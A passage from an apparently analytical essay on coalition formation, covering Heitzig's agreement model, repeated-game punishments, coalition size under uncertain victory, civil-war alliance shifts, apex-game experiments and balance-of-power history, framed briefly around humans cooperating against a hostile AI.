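The players in the purge model can't make binding promises, but those in Heitzig's (2026) *Does the grand coalition form?* can. They sign agreements that may build on earlier ones, as when two groups of countries that have each linked their carbon markets link up with each other. Everyone covered by an agreement must sign it. In one version of the model, ending an agreement requires everyone's consent, and in the other any member can end it alone. Cancelling a smaller agreement also cancels every larger one built on it. The signatories split what an agreement adds to their joint payoff, and each gets a positive share. Heitzig assumes that the grand coalition produces the highest total, as in the version of the three-player game where the third member adds to the prize.

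He asks separately whether players ever reach full cooperation and whether it lasts once they do. He proves that it lasts, no matter how patient the players are or which rule governs exit. Suppose that one member can end agreements and would gain by breaking up the grand coalition. If this member cancels only the final agreement, everyone returns to the situation just before they signed it, which the member has already chosen to leave. If the member wants to cancel a smaller agreement inside it, they could and would have done so instead of signing the final one, so a player who plans to break up the coalition never joins it.

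The proof requires payoffs that never change, so it doesn't apply to a wartime alliance whose enemy has just surrendered. It also doesn't cover the case where one member leaves and the others stay together.

Reaching full cooperation is harder, but Heitzig proves that it happens under any one of three conditions. The first is that players care little about the future and every agreement benefits its signatories. Players then only add agreements, and n players reach the grand coalition in at most n − 1 steps. The second is that there are only three players and, if one member can end agreements, no exact ties. A pair then never breaks up, because a member who gained by forming it would also have to gain by dissolving it, which is impossible.

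The third condition limits how much players can gain from the order of signing. An early agreement can improve its members' bargaining position in the final one. Let γ be the smallest amount by which full cooperation raises the total payoff, and let wᵢ be player i's bargaining weight, the fraction of that gain he receives. Let Sᵢ be the most that earlier agreements can shift his payoff relative to that weight. When ending agreements requires unanimity, full cooperation forms if

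Sᵢ < wᵢγ for every player.

With four equal players and γ = 16, for example, the order of signing must make a difference of less than 4 to each player.

Heitzig's four-player example breaks this limit by a wide margin. Players A, B, C and D have equal weights, and each period counts half as much as the one before. The table gives their payoffs per period in four situations that follow one another in a loop.

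| Agreements in force | A, B, C, D get now | They would get if all four merged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 112, 128 | 4, 4, 116, 132 |
| A with B | 120, 120, 0, 0 | 124, 124, 4, 4 |
| A with B, and C with D | 0, 0, 120, 120 | 4, 4, 124, 124 |
| C with D | 0, 0, −8, 8 | 64, 64, 56, 72 |

A and B join up and take the whole 240 that C and D had been getting. C and D then join up and take it back. A and B cancel their agreement, which is now worthless. With A and B apart, C and D gain nothing from their own agreement, so they cancel it too, and everyone is back at the start.

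A full merger would give all four players more per period at every stage, but it never happens because the players who are temporarily weak refuse to make the current division permanent. At the start, A and B refuse because a merger would fix their payoffs at 4 each, while the loop gives each of them a discounted average of 32. Once A and B have formed a coalition, they would welcome a merger, but C and D refuse. As a result, the group averages 180 per period when it could have 256.

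This example no longer works under the paper's current definitions. Heitzig found it using an earlier version of the model, which compared each move with the value of the current situation and didn't treat staying there as a move. The revised model lets any player propose staying put. At some point in a loop each player's prospects must fall, and just before that point he would rather stay. Heitzig proves that this rules out any loop with a fixed order. A loop with a random order might still exist, so whether full cooperation can fail to form is an open question, although parts of the paper's discussion still describe the failure as established. Heitzig also found no loops in several hundred examples each of a public goods model and a model of competing firms, but that search used the earlier definition.

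Faster negotiation makes the problem harder. In the model, the group loses 1 − δ times the payoff it is missing for each period it spends outside the grand coalition, where δ is the discount factor. If players discount the future by 5 per cent a year, δ is 0.95 with one round of talks a year and about 0.999994 with one an hour. With hourly talks, players therefore lose almost nothing by holding out for one more round. Heitzig argues that automated negotiators will move towards such frequent rounds, and that a single party will often be able to end an agreement. If the negotiators also share gains period by period, he can neither prove that full cooperation forms nor show that it fails.

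This argument holds only if the risk of collapse per round shrinks as rounds get shorter. Heitzig's formula is δ = (1 − β)e^(−ρΔt), where β is the chance that talks break down in a given round, ρ is the players' impatience and Δt is the length of the round. If β stays at 1 per cent, δ can't rise above 0.99, however short the rounds are. Fast negotiators would be in the hard case only if their talks were also very unlikely to break down in any given round.

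Heitzig's main remedy is to share the long-term gain from an agreement instead of the gain in each period. If every agreement also leaves its signatories jointly no worse off in the long run, the grand coalition forms within n − 1 steps for any δ and under either exit rule. He also suggests that software agents could put up collateral that they lose if they leave without the others' consent.

### Future rewards and side payments

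Partners without binding agreements can still reward and punish one another later. In *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, Ali and Liu (2026) ask what these rewards and punishments can achieve when groups as well as individuals can break an arrangement. Their first example has three people, Ann, Bella and Carol, and a room that only two can share. Each row of the table gives one person's monthly payoff.

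| | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bella | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| Carol | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

If they choose only once, no pair is stable. For example, when Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both do better together. Now suppose they choose again every month, and everyone expects that if Bella deserts Ann for Carol, Ann and Carol will share from the next month on. Bella would get 3 for one month and 1 from then on, which averages 3(1 − δ) + δ. If δ is at least 1/2, this is no more than the 2 she already gets, so she turns Carol down. The threat is credible because the same rule applies to every pair, so anyone who deserts a partner ends up alone.

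Carol would gain from the desertion, and the punishment doesn't affect her. The punishment still works because a pair needs both members to desert, so deterring one is enough. Ali and Liu prove that if players are patient enough and no two have identical interests, this method can support almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on him. Patient players could also sustain any division in Baron and Ferejohn's model, but the punishments there had to deter only individuals.

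The method can protect an equal split of 100 among three players who divide a new 100 every month. If A and B exclude C, the players blame A and give him nothing from then on, while B and C share equally. Even if A takes the entire 100 that month, he averages only 100(1 − δ), which is less than his usual 33 if δ is above 2/3. B and C have reason to keep excluding him, because anyone who lets him back in will be excluded next.

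Partners who always gain and lose together can't be divided like this. Ali and Liu give the example of two players who each get 1 if they coordinate and 0 otherwise. No scheme can keep their payoffs below 1, because they would both break it and any punishment would have to hurt both. If one of the outcomes where they fail to coordinate is slightly better for one player and slightly worse for the other, a scheme can push patient players' payoffs close to 0.

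Side payments might restore that unity, since a partner who gains can compensate one who loses. In the room example with δ = 0.9, deserting Ann lowers Bella's payoff by an average of 0.8 a month and raises Carol's by 1.9. If the payoffs are in money, Carol could pay Bella 10 at the start and both would gain from deserting Ann.

According to Ali and Liu, this undermines the scheme only if the payment is secret. If everyone can see who pays whom, the punishment can depend on the payment. For example, Bella could become the outcast if Carol pays her less than 1. If Carol pays 1 or more, Ann and Bella could go back to sharing, and Carol would have paid at least as much as her month with Bella was worth to her. At δ = 0.9, no payment then makes both Carol and Bella better off.

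Ali and Liu find the same contrast in labour markets. When everyone can see past wages, repeated dealings can support a wide range of wages, and either workers or firms may capture much of the gain. When only the employer and employee know a wage, the only possible outcomes are those in the core of the one-period market. Secret payments also undermine equal-sharing schemes in committees where some members have a veto. The game with 100 has an empty core, so if payments were secret, probably no division would be stable.

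These punishments also work only if the players who would carry them out are still in the game. The great powers could exclude a rival one year and readmit it the next, as they did with France, but in the purge model expelled players never return. After players 4 and 5 have removed player 3, nobody is left to punish player 5 for removing player 4, so player 4 cannot rely on player 5's promise of future rewards.

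## How large a coalition grows when victory is uncertain

In the purge model, any group with more than half of the power is certain to win, but in war no fixed number of members guarantees victory. Each new member raises the coalition's chance of winning but leaves a smaller share of the prize for everyone else if it wins. A simple model can show at what size the members would want to stop adding others.

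### Stopping at an even chance

Thirty equally strong parties face a common enemy. Its strength, A, is 10, which means that it is as strong as ten of them together. If k parties form a coalition and fight, they win with probability

p = k^m/(k^m + A^m)

and then split a prize V equally. The exponent m measures how much relative strength matters. A coalition twice as strong as the enemy has odds of 2 to 1 if m is 1, and 4 to 1 if m is 2.

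Each member expects pV/k. If the coalition grows by 1 per cent, each share of the prize falls by about 1 per cent, while the chance of winning rises by about m(1 − p) per cent. The members gain from growing as long as m(1 − p) is greater than 1, so for any m above 1 they stop at

p = 1 − 1/m.

With m = 2, they stop when they are exactly as strong as the enemy, which gives them an even chance of winning. The table shows this for a prize of 100.

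| Members | Chance of winning | Share after a victory | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 20 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 50% | 10 | 5.0 |
| 11 | 55% | 9.1 | 4.98 |
| 20 | 80% | 5 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 90% | 3.3 | 3.0 |

An eleventh member would improve the coalition's odds of winning but slightly lower the expected payoff of each of the first ten. They therefore turn away twenty possible partners and accept a 50 per cent risk of defeat, even though a coalition of all thirty would have a 90 per cent chance of winning.

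If m is 1, a member's expected share is 100/(k + 10), which falls with every recruit, so nobody wants an ally. As m rises above 2, the members want better odds of winning, but the coalition hardly grows. At m = 3 it has 13 members and a 69 per cent chance of winning. At m = 50, the stronger side almost always wins, and the members want Riker's minimum winning coalition, which has 11 members and a 99 per cent chance. Whatever m is, they never want a coalition more than about 1.32 times as strong as the enemy.

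### When defeat costs more than the prize

So far, a defeated member has lost only his chance at the prize. Suppose he also suffers a loss L, such as the destruction of his country. Victory instead of defeat is now worth V/k + L to him, and the members stop growing where

m(1 − p)(1 + Lk/V) = 1.

With m = 2, A = 10 and a prize of 100, this gives k = L + √(L² + 100).

| Loss to each member in defeat | Members wanted | Chance of winning |
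|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% |
| 5 | 16 | 72% |
| 10 | 24 | 85% |
| 13.3 | 30 | 90% |

The members want all thirty parties in the coalition once L reaches about 0.13V, which is four times the 3.3 each would get from an equal split after a victory.

The loss L needed to make the members want every party in the coalition depends on how strong the enemy is. If all the parties together would win with probability p, L must be at least 1/(m(1 − p)) − 1 equal shares. Against an enemy only as strong as three parties, all thirty would win 99 per cent of the time, and the last recruits would add so little to the chance of winning that L would have to be about 50 equal shares. Against an enemy as strong as all thirty together, the members would want everyone even if L were zero.

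These conditions describe whom the members would admit. An outsider may still prefer to stay out if doing so lets him avoid the loss, or if he will benefit from the others' victory without fighting.

### How much depends on the assumptions

This result depends mostly on the equal split. Suppose the ten founders, with L at zero, offer the other twenty a smaller share, so that after a victory each founder gets 6 and each latecomer gets 2. At a 90 per cent chance of winning, a founder expects 5.4 instead of 5, and a latecomer expects 1.8 instead of nothing. All thirty therefore prefer the larger coalition. Like Butterworth's player 4, the latecomers accept a smaller share in return for a place in the coalition, but they have to trust the founders to hand over that share after the war.

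The model also assumes that outsiders are passive. If the twenty who are left out form two rival coalitions of ten, four equally strong sides compete for the prize, each with a 25 per cent chance of winning. Every party then expects 2.5, less than the 3 it would expect if all thirty fought together. But the full coalition still isn't safe, because twenty members could expel the other ten and expect 3.3 each, even if those ten fought on as rivals.

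A third assumption is that the winners divide a fixed prize. If every member enjoyed the whole benefit of victory however many took part, new members would only improve the odds, and the coalition would admit everyone. Much smaller departures from the assumption have the same effect. With m = 2 and no extra loss from defeat, the members want all thirty to join if doubling the coalition reduces each member's benefit by about 13 per cent instead of by half.

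The assumption that parties are equal matters less for the arithmetic. If they differ in strength and divide the prize in proportion to it, the same formulas hold with total strength in place of k. But the formulas leave out any fear a party might have of a stronger partner.

Finally, the model assumes that the parties coordinate perfectly. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions*, which estimates countries' military effectiveness from data on international disputes, points out that free riding and competition between partners keep a coalition's power from equalling the sum of its members' power. Suppose k parties fight only as well as k^0.8 perfectly coordinated ones, so ten fight like about six and thirty like about fifteen. If defeat brings no extra loss, the preferred coalition then has 13 members instead of 10, but its chance of winning is only 38 per cent.

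### Models in which the winners may fight each other

Economists have studied alliances whose members must still settle who gets what after they win. In *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, Skaperdas (1998) gave three players fixed strengths and found that two of them ally against the third if and only if the contest has increasing returns to strength. The weaker players tend to ally against the strongest.

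In the formula above, increasing returns means that m is greater than 1. Three equal players who fight separately each win a third of the time. If m is 2, two allies beat the third player 80 per cent of the time. Even if they then fight each other on equal terms, each has a 40 per cent chance of winning the prize. If m is 1, the allies win two-thirds of the time, and each has the same one-third chance as when fighting alone.

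Garfinkel (2004), in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, let players choose how hard to fight and found that alliances can form even without increasing returns. Each ally supplies his own effort but shares the winnings, so he fights less hard than he would alone. If everyone belongs to an alliance, everyone wastes less effort on fighting. The table applies her formulas to twelve players and a prize of 100, and gives each player's expected winnings minus the effort he spends fighting.

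| How the twelve players divide | If allies fight over the winnings | If allies share peacefully |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve individuals | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Six pairs | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Two groups of six | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| One group of twelve | 0.7 | 8.3 |

If allies fight over what they win, an alliance of all twelve players leaves them no better off than fighting as individuals, because it only postpones the fight. Garfinkel found that if players expect one departure to set off others, any division into equal-sized alliances of two or more members is stable, except the all-inclusive alliance. An all-inclusive alliance becomes possible if allies can share peacefully. When alliances differ in size, free riding makes the larger ones less likely to win, whereas the thirty-party model assumes they are more likely to win.

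Allies may have more reason to fight hard if each one's effort makes the others' more useful. According to Konishi and Pan (2021), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, meaningful alliances form only if this complementarity is neither very weak nor very strong.

Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran (2002), in *When does universal peace prevail?*, assumed that winners share the prize equally and without a fight. A single group of everyone is then the most efficient arrangement, because nobody spends anything on conflict. Whether a member wants to leave depends on what he expects the others to do. Applying a formula from Bloch (2010), *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, to twelve players with a prize of 100 and a constant cost per unit of effort gives each player 8.3 in the full group. A player who leaves can expect 0.7 if his departure breaks up the whole group, but 84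 if the other eleven stay together, because each of them would get only an eleventh of the prize and so would put up little resistance.

Bloch and his co-authors then let players form groups one after another and foresee how the others would respond, and the only outcome was the all-inclusive group. They also found that members have less reason to leave when groups coordinate their members' efforts, because a deserter then faces a stronger opponent.

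In these models, the all-inclusive coalition does well because it has nobody left to fight. An all-human coalition would not have that advantage, since it would still face the AI.

### Changing sides in civil wars

Groups in a civil war often change allies, so their choices can show what size of coalition they prefer. In *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012), the political scientist Fotini Christia argued that every group wants a coalition just large enough to win, so that it gets the largest possible share of power after the war.

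She combined this with the fear of a stronger ally. Nobody can force the strongest partner to share power after the war, so a weaker partner may abandon an alliance that is about to win. In their data for *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, Phillips and Wolford report that at least two members later went to war with each other in 12 of 26 war-winning coalitions since 1815. Davis, however, attributes post-war quarrels between great powers mainly to political and ideological differences in *Victims of Success?*.

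Christia developed her theory from the wars in Afghanistan (1992–98) and Bosnia (1992–95) and tested it on earlier wars in both countries. In Afghanistan, the Uzbek general Abdul Rashid Dostum was first an ally and then an enemy of the Tajik commander Ahmad Shah Massoud. The Hazara leader Abdul Ali Mazari fought against the Pashtun leader Gulbuddin Hekmatyar and later beside him. These shifts kept any one group from becoming dominant until the Taliban persuaded many factions to join them. By the autumn of 1998 the Taliban held almost 90 per cent of the country.

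She also assembled data on 53 civil wars with more than two sides, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Alliances changed at least once in 45 of the wars and at least three times in 27. On average, they changed about once every three years. In the average war, 46 per cent of the original groups split or underwent an internal takeover. According to the appendix of *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars*, wars with more than two sides lasted eight years longer on average than wars with two.

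These figures are good evidence that ethnicity and religion don't fix who fights whom, since neither changes every few years. They are weaker evidence for minimum winning coalitions, because groups would also change sides often if they sold their support to the highest bidder or joined whoever was ahead. A long war also gives groups more time to split, so the length of a war may partly explain the number of sides, rather than the reverse.

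Three reviewers debated the book with Christia in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues 2013). Costantino Pischedda objected that she had ignored the risk of losing. A group that leaves an oversized alliance prolongs the war, and the closer an alliance is to the bare minimum, the smaller the setback that can defeat it. In the thirty-party model, including the loss L from defeat raises the preferred coalition size from 10 to as many as 30. Christia replied that winning as the weaker partner can also destroy a group. If a group expects its allies to harm it as much after a victory as the enemy would after a defeat, L gives it no reason to want a larger coalition.

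Pischedda also listed rebels who fought each other while the government was far stronger than all of them. In Algeria in the mid-1950s, the National Liberation Front destroyed a rival movement although France had 400,000 troops in the country and the Front had at most 20,000 regular fighters. He suggested that rebels may attack rivals to take over their supporters and become strong enough to threaten the government. Christia answered that her theory is probabilistic and that groups in her data changed sides less often when the government was dominant.

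Christia's own Bosnian case is harder for her to explain. Bosnian Muslims and Croats began the war as allies against the Serbs, the strongest side. They fought each other in 1993 and 1994, when the Serbs were even stronger, and reunited under pressure from the United States. Christia explained the break by the balance of power within particular regions. She agreed that more research is needed on when groups respond to the regional balance instead of the national one. Until someone can specify this in advance, a defender of the theory can choose whichever level fits the case.

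Another reviewer, Zachariah Mampilly, pointed out that leaders can't always take their followers with them when they switch sides. When a Tamil Tiger commander in eastern Sri Lanka broke with the organisation and sided with the government, many of his fighters deserted and many eastern Tamils stayed loyal to the Tigers. A new ally may therefore bring less strength than he had before he switched.

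A later study casts more doubt on power as the main explanation. Balcells, Chen and Pischedda (2022), in *Do Birds of a Feather Flock Together?*, examined 665 pairs of rebel organisations that fought the same government at some time between 1946 and 2015. They estimated a 40 per cent chance of an alliance in a given year if both groups were Marxist or both Islamist, and 24 per cent otherwise. Shared ethnicity had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Having one group with at least two-thirds of all the rebel fighters made no detectable difference. That share is a crude measure of power, and the study leaves out alliances between rebels and governments, which were part of Christia's theory. But it suggests that many groups choose partners who share their aims, as Axelrod expected political parties to do.

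### Coalitions in wars between states

Wolford reports in *The Politics of Military Coalitions* that about 40 per cent of the interstate wars of the past two centuries had more than one state on at least one side. He describes these coalitions as transactions. Fighting is costly, so a state that wants help has to offer its partners money, a share of the spoils or a say in strategy. It weighs what each partner would receive against the military benefit that partner would bring. A coalition can therefore stop growing because the next partner wants too much, even if nobody has calculated the smallest number of states that could win.

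Researchers who study these wars statistically have mostly tested whether coalitions win, which shows only whether members improve the odds. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2022) studied 492 battles between 1900 and 2003 and found that coalitions won more often than states fighting alone and suffered fewer casualties, but that coalitions that included non-state forces lost most of their battles. Morey (2018) used data on all wars since 1816 and found that coalitions do better when their members hand over more control to a central command.

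*The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (Graham, Gartzke and Fariss, 2015) covers wars and lesser military disputes from 1816 to 2000. States with larger coalitions were more likely to win major contests, and democracies fought alongside larger coalitions than other states did. Coalition size accounted for most of democracies' advantage in war.

Part of the link between size and victory may arise because states prefer to join a side that already looks likely to win. If so, p in the thirty-party model would rise more slowly with k than the raw comparison suggests.

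Graham and his co-authors suggest that democracies may attract more partners because their war aims are easier to share without diluting the spoils. If so, the model's explanation for larger coalitions when the prize isn't fixed applies to democracies. But democracies may also have more friends, and counting partners isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

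## Many weak parties against one strong one

In the thirty-party model, losing one member made a coalition only slightly less likely to win. In an apex game, the strong player needs only one partner, while the weak players can beat it only if they all unite, so one weak player can decide the outcome by joining the strong player.

Suppose the strong player has three votes, four weak players have one each, and a coalition needs four of the seven votes to win a prize of 100. The size principle allows the weak players to unite. Their union is a minimal winning coalition, because it would lose if it expelled any member. It has four votes, the same as the strong player and one partner, so both are minimum winning coalitions by weight. The pair is smaller only in number of members. If each coalition splits the prize evenly, a weak player gets 25 in the union and 50 as the strong player's partner.

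The union of the weak needs all its members to win, and if one leaves, nobody can take his place. The pair also needs both its members, but the strong player can replace a partner who leaves with any of the other three.

*Selective Incentives in an Apex Game* (Oliver, 1980) compared the position of the weak players to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if nobody did. A sensible strong player offers one of the weak players slightly more than the 25 he could get from their union, and then keeps his word. If the others are loyal to the union, the weak player gains by accepting. If one of them is already negotiating with the strong player, the union can't form, and the weak player must compete for the place in the strong player's coalition or get nothing.

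The strong player has to offer more when the weak players are more likely to unite. If they have no prospect of uniting, they underbid one another until he keeps nearly everything. If they might unite, he must offer a partner more than 25, so a weak player gains most by deserting when the others are most loyal. Oliver argued that if the strong player kept dropping partners for others who would accept less, he would force the weak to unite and would end up with nothing.

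### How often the weak should unite

*Noncooperative Bargaining in Apex Games and the Kernel* (Montero 1999) solves the game under rules like Baron and Ferejohn's, in which a randomly drawn player makes each proposal. Suppose delay does not reduce the value of the prize (δ = 1), and let s and w be the continuation values of the strong player and of each weak player, as fractions of the prize. A weak proposer needs three more votes, which he can get by offering s to the strong player or w to each of the other three weak players, for a total of 3w.

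Neither option can be cheaper than the other. If the strong player were cheaper, every weak proposer would choose him, and he would be in every winning coalition, which would raise his value. If he were more expensive, every weak proposer would leave him out, which would lower it. So s = 3w, and since the five values add up to the whole prize,

w = 1/7 and s = 3/7.

The strong player keeps 6/7 when he proposes and gets 3/7 when a weak proposer chooses him. A weak proposer keeps 4/7 with either kind of coalition, so he is indifferent between them. How often he chooses each one follows from the strong player's value. Let θ be the strong player's chance of proposing, and λ the chance that a weak proposer chooses him. What he expects from his own proposals and from those of the weak must add up to 3/7:

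(6/7)θ + (3/7)(1 − θ)λ = 3/7.

The table gives the result for two ways of drawing the proposer.

| | Chance to propose follows votes | Equal chances for all five |
|---|---|---|
| The strong player proposes | 3/7 | 1/5 |
| A weak proposer chooses the strong player | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| The weak unite | 3/7 | 1/5 |
| Strong player's average share when he wins | 75% | 54% |
| Strong player's expected share overall | 43% | 43% |

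In both columns, the weak unite as often as the strong player proposes. This holds for any θ up to one-half, because the equation reduces to (1 − θ)λ = 1 − 2θ, so the strong player wins with probability θ + (1 − 2θ), or 1 − θ. The weak unite more often when he makes more of the proposals because he earns twice as much from proposing as from being chosen. If they went on choosing him as often as before, they would have to offer him too large a share to make him worth choosing. Once θ is above one-half, weak proposers always try to unite, but they get fewer chances to propose. Under these rules the weak never unite more than half of the time.

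When every player is equally likely to propose a coalition, the number of weak players strongly affects how often they unite against the strong one. A group of 100 weak players unites in only one game in 101. If a player's chance of proposing is proportional to its votes, the same group still unites in just under half of games.

A coalition of the weaker players can be worth a lot to them even if it seldom forms. In *The Paradox of New Members*, Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2007) started with three players who had 3, 2 and 2 votes and needed five votes to pass a division of 120 points. No division could pass without the strongest player, who in theory could expect 118 points. The researchers then added a fourth player with one vote. This vote was no use to the strongest player, but it gave the other three exactly the five votes they needed. In theory, the strongest player's expected earnings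 fell to about 45 points, although the other three would unite only when the newcomer proposed, which was a quarter of the time. In an experiment with 160 students, the two original weaker players earned more on average after the newcomer joined.

Montero's review shows that other models of the apex game give quite different answers. In the model by Chatterjee and his co-authors, whoever rejects an offer makes the next one. The weak then don't have to compete with each other, and the strong player splits the prize evenly with one of them. Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson let players form links with one another, and in their model all the weak unite. If a weak player linked with the strong one, the strong player would go on to recruit others, and the weak player would end up with less than he would have got from the union. Whether the weak unite therefore depends on whether a weak player who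 leaves the others can trust the strong player to stop at one partner.

### What players do

Selten and Schuster (1968), in *Psychological Variables and Coalition-Forming Behaviour*, reported an early experiment in which people bargained freely and face to face in five-player apex games. According to Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2005), in *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining*, ten of the twelve games ended in a minimal winning coalition. Eight of those ten coalitions included the strong player, whose partner got 44 per cent of the prize on average. Horowitz and Rapoport (1974), in *Test of the Kernel and Two Bargaining Set Models*, had players bargain by computer using only a fixed set of messages. The strong player won 11 of 12 comparable games, and his partner averaged 28 per cent.

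The weak thus united in three of these 22 coalitions, which is not clearly a failure. An apex game with five players has five minimal winning coalitions, and only one of them is the union of the weak, as Joe Oppenheimer, who reviewed Oliver's 1980 article, pointed out to her. If all five were equally likely, the weak would unite in four or five games out of 22, not far above the three observed.

Fréchette and his co-authors ran a larger test at Ohio State University. Groups of five divided $60. One member had three votes, and each member's chance of proposing was proportional to their votes. The table covers minimal winning coalitions, which made up about two-thirds to three-quarters of all coalitions.

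| | Theory | Inexperienced players | Experienced players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak proposers who chose the strong player | 25% | 70% | 74% |
| Weak proposer's share with the strong player | 57% | 47% | 52% |
| Weak proposer's share with the other weak players | 57% | 32% | 33% |
| Strong proposer's share | 86% | 72% | 67% |

The strong player took less than the theory predicts when he proposed, but weak proposers chose him far more often than predicted. If everyone's proposals were equally likely to pass, about one in six of these coalitions would have united the weak players against him, not the predicted three in seven. The figures for strong proposers come from only six inexperienced and three experienced players.

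The weak proposers had a good reason to avoid one another. In theory, three weak votes together cost about $26, the same as the strong player's vote. But people dislike small shares whatever their bargaining position, so partnering with several of them is expensive. Among inexperienced players, the average weak voter wanted about $12 to accept, or about $36 for three, while the average strong voter wanted about $22. Offering the average price was also riskier with three partners. Each voter would accept such an offer about half the time, so if they decided independently, all three would accept only about one time in eight.

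In a second version, the strong player kept only a third of what he won, as if he had to share it with two party colleagues. The theory predicts no change, but the strong player now held out for about $29. The weak voters asked for less than before, so three of them together cost slightly less than he did. Weak proposers now chose him only about 40 per cent of the time. The weak players united much more often once the strong player demanded more, as Oliver's argument about overreaching would suggest.

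The bargaining rules can also make a union of the weak players very unlikely. In a third version, players took turns naming the share they wanted, until a group with enough votes had made demands that totalled no more than the $60. A weak player who spoke after the strong one could close a deal with him at once. In theory, the weak players unite under these rules only if the strong player is the last of the five to speak, which happens about 3 per cent of the time. In the experiment, no minimal winning coalition was a union of the weak.

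### Punishing deserters

In a 1980 experiment, Oliver tested whether weak players would unite if they could punish one another. Groups of three students at the University of North Carolina played the weak side of a four-player apex game. An assistant played the strong player and offered an even split of the $2.70 prize to a different student each round. The students would have earned twice as much by uniting every round as by accepting these offers. They united in 20 per cent of rounds without punishment, and in 62 per cent when each could take up to 90 cents from the others after every round.

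Punishment also changed how the students saw the game. Afterwards, 81 per cent of those who could punish said that repeatedly uniting was the best way to earn money, compared with 15 per cent of those who could not. Nearly half of those who could punish also felt sorry for the strong player.

Rewards for loyalty should work much less well than fines for desertion, because a union that needs every member has to reward all of them. In the game with four weak players and a prize of 100, the strong player would rather give a deserter almost everything than win nothing, so a deserter could get up to 75 more than his share of 25 in the union. A fine of 75 would be enough to stop him, and nobody has to pay it if the threat works. A reward would have to be worth 75 to each of the four, or 300 in total, which is three times the prize.

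Oliver (1984) tested this in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives* with 54 groups of four students. After each round, the students could hand out both rewards and punishments, and she varied the size of each. When the two together were too small to outweigh the most a deserter could gain, the weak united in 10 to 20 per cent of rounds. When they were large enough, the weak united more often, especially in later rounds. Larger punishments made a significant difference, but larger rewards did not.

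Punishments also did harm. Even in rounds when all four had united, the students used a fifth of their available punishments on each other, which in many groups risked starting a cycle of retaliation. The students could reward and punish anonymously and without giving anything up. Real allies would usually have to give something up to punish a deserter, who could often tell who had punished him.

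### States facing a rising power

In international relations, states balance when they combine against a powerful state and bandwagon when they join it. According to balance-of-power theory, states can balance without loyalty to one another, because each wants to survive and so has its own reason to stop any state from dominating the rest. Jervis, whose study of post-war concerts was discussed above, lists the conditions for this. There must be several states of roughly equal power, although several small ones may be able to balance a large one. They must want to stay independent, accept war as a tool, and be free to ally with whomever they need, regardless of ideology or old hatreds.

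Even then, according to Jervis, a coalition against a would-be dominant power is hard to form. Its members worry that their partners will grow too strong or make a separate peace, so they may compete to offer the enemy generous terms. A separate peace corresponds to desertion in the apex game, and each ally's fear of it gives the others a reason to make peace first.

Unlike most laboratory prizes, conquered territory makes the winner stronger. Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose built this into the model in their book *The Balance of Power* (1989). In it, states hold resources that they can seize from one another or give away, and a state with more than half of the total can conquer all the others.

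Suppose three states have resources of 5, 4 and 3. The two larger states could conquer the smallest and divide its resources so that each ended up with 6, which would leave neither able to conquer the other. The smallest state can try to break up this alliance by offering one of the larger states a better deal. It can also protect itself by giving 1 unit to the largest state, which changes the distribution to 6, 4 and 2. The largest state then has exactly half the resources, and the middle state won't help it gain more, because it would then be strong enough to conquer both of the others. The largest state has no reason to join an attack that brings it nothing.

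The same logic gives weak states some protection in an apex game. If the strong state has 3 of the 7 units and the others have 1 each, it holds a majority once it gains more than half a unit. A weak state that helps it conquer a neighbour is then at its mercy, much like the partner of a strong player in the purge model. Weak states that look ahead should therefore be harder to recruit than students who play for cash.

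In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), Randall Schweller argued that states often bandwagon, or join the stronger side, because they hope to gain, and that they can do so without being threatened. Other scholars had mostly treated bandwagoning as surrender to a threat. In Schweller's account, states that are content with what they have tend to balance against a rising power, while those that want more are tempted to join it.

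Italy's entry into the Second World War fits this argument. Mussolini declared war in June 1940, when France was already close to defeat, and hoped for a share of the spoils. Such a choice need not be permanent. Bavaria sided with Napoleon in 1805, gained territory and became a kingdom, then changed sides in October 1813, after his disastrous invasion of Russia. Bavaria benefited from both decisions, but the first helped Napoleon to dominate Germany.

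Scholars dispute how often balancing works. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and colleagues looked beyond modern Europe, where most of the theory's evidence comes from. They studied eight cases covering more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency for systems of states to stay balanced. In ancient China, one of the eight cases, Qin's six rivals repeatedly allied against it, but Qin broke up their alliances by dealing with members separately and conquered all six between 230 and 221 BC.

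Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni disputed the study's conclusions in a 2009 reply, and the original group defended them. Who is right depends partly on what the theory is supposed to predict. If it predicts that no state will come to dominate the others, Qin's victory over the other six states counts against it. The weaker prediction that threatened states will try to combine is easier to defend, and the repeated alliances against Qin support it.

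Unlike the weak players in an apex game, successful coalitions of states have usually been able to win without every possible member. When the allies beat Napoleon at Leipzig in October 1813, Denmark was still on his side, and so was Saxony until part of its army changed sides during the battle. The coalition could win without them, but if it had needed every state in Europe, either one could have saved Napoleon by staying loyal.

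## When outsiders share in the benefit

If the allies defeated Napoleon, neutral states would be rid of him too. Economists call a benefit a public good if nobody can keep outsiders from enjoying it and one party's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. A stable climate is the usual example, and survival against a hostile AI would be another. A coalition that produces a public good has no reason to turn anyone away, since a new member takes nothing from the others and may share the work. But each party has a reason to stay out and let the others do the work, which economists call free-riding.

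### Why the treaty stops at three

The standard model of this problem comes from two papers on environmental treaties, Carraro and Siniscalco's *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993) and Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No court can make a country sign a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty is stable only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

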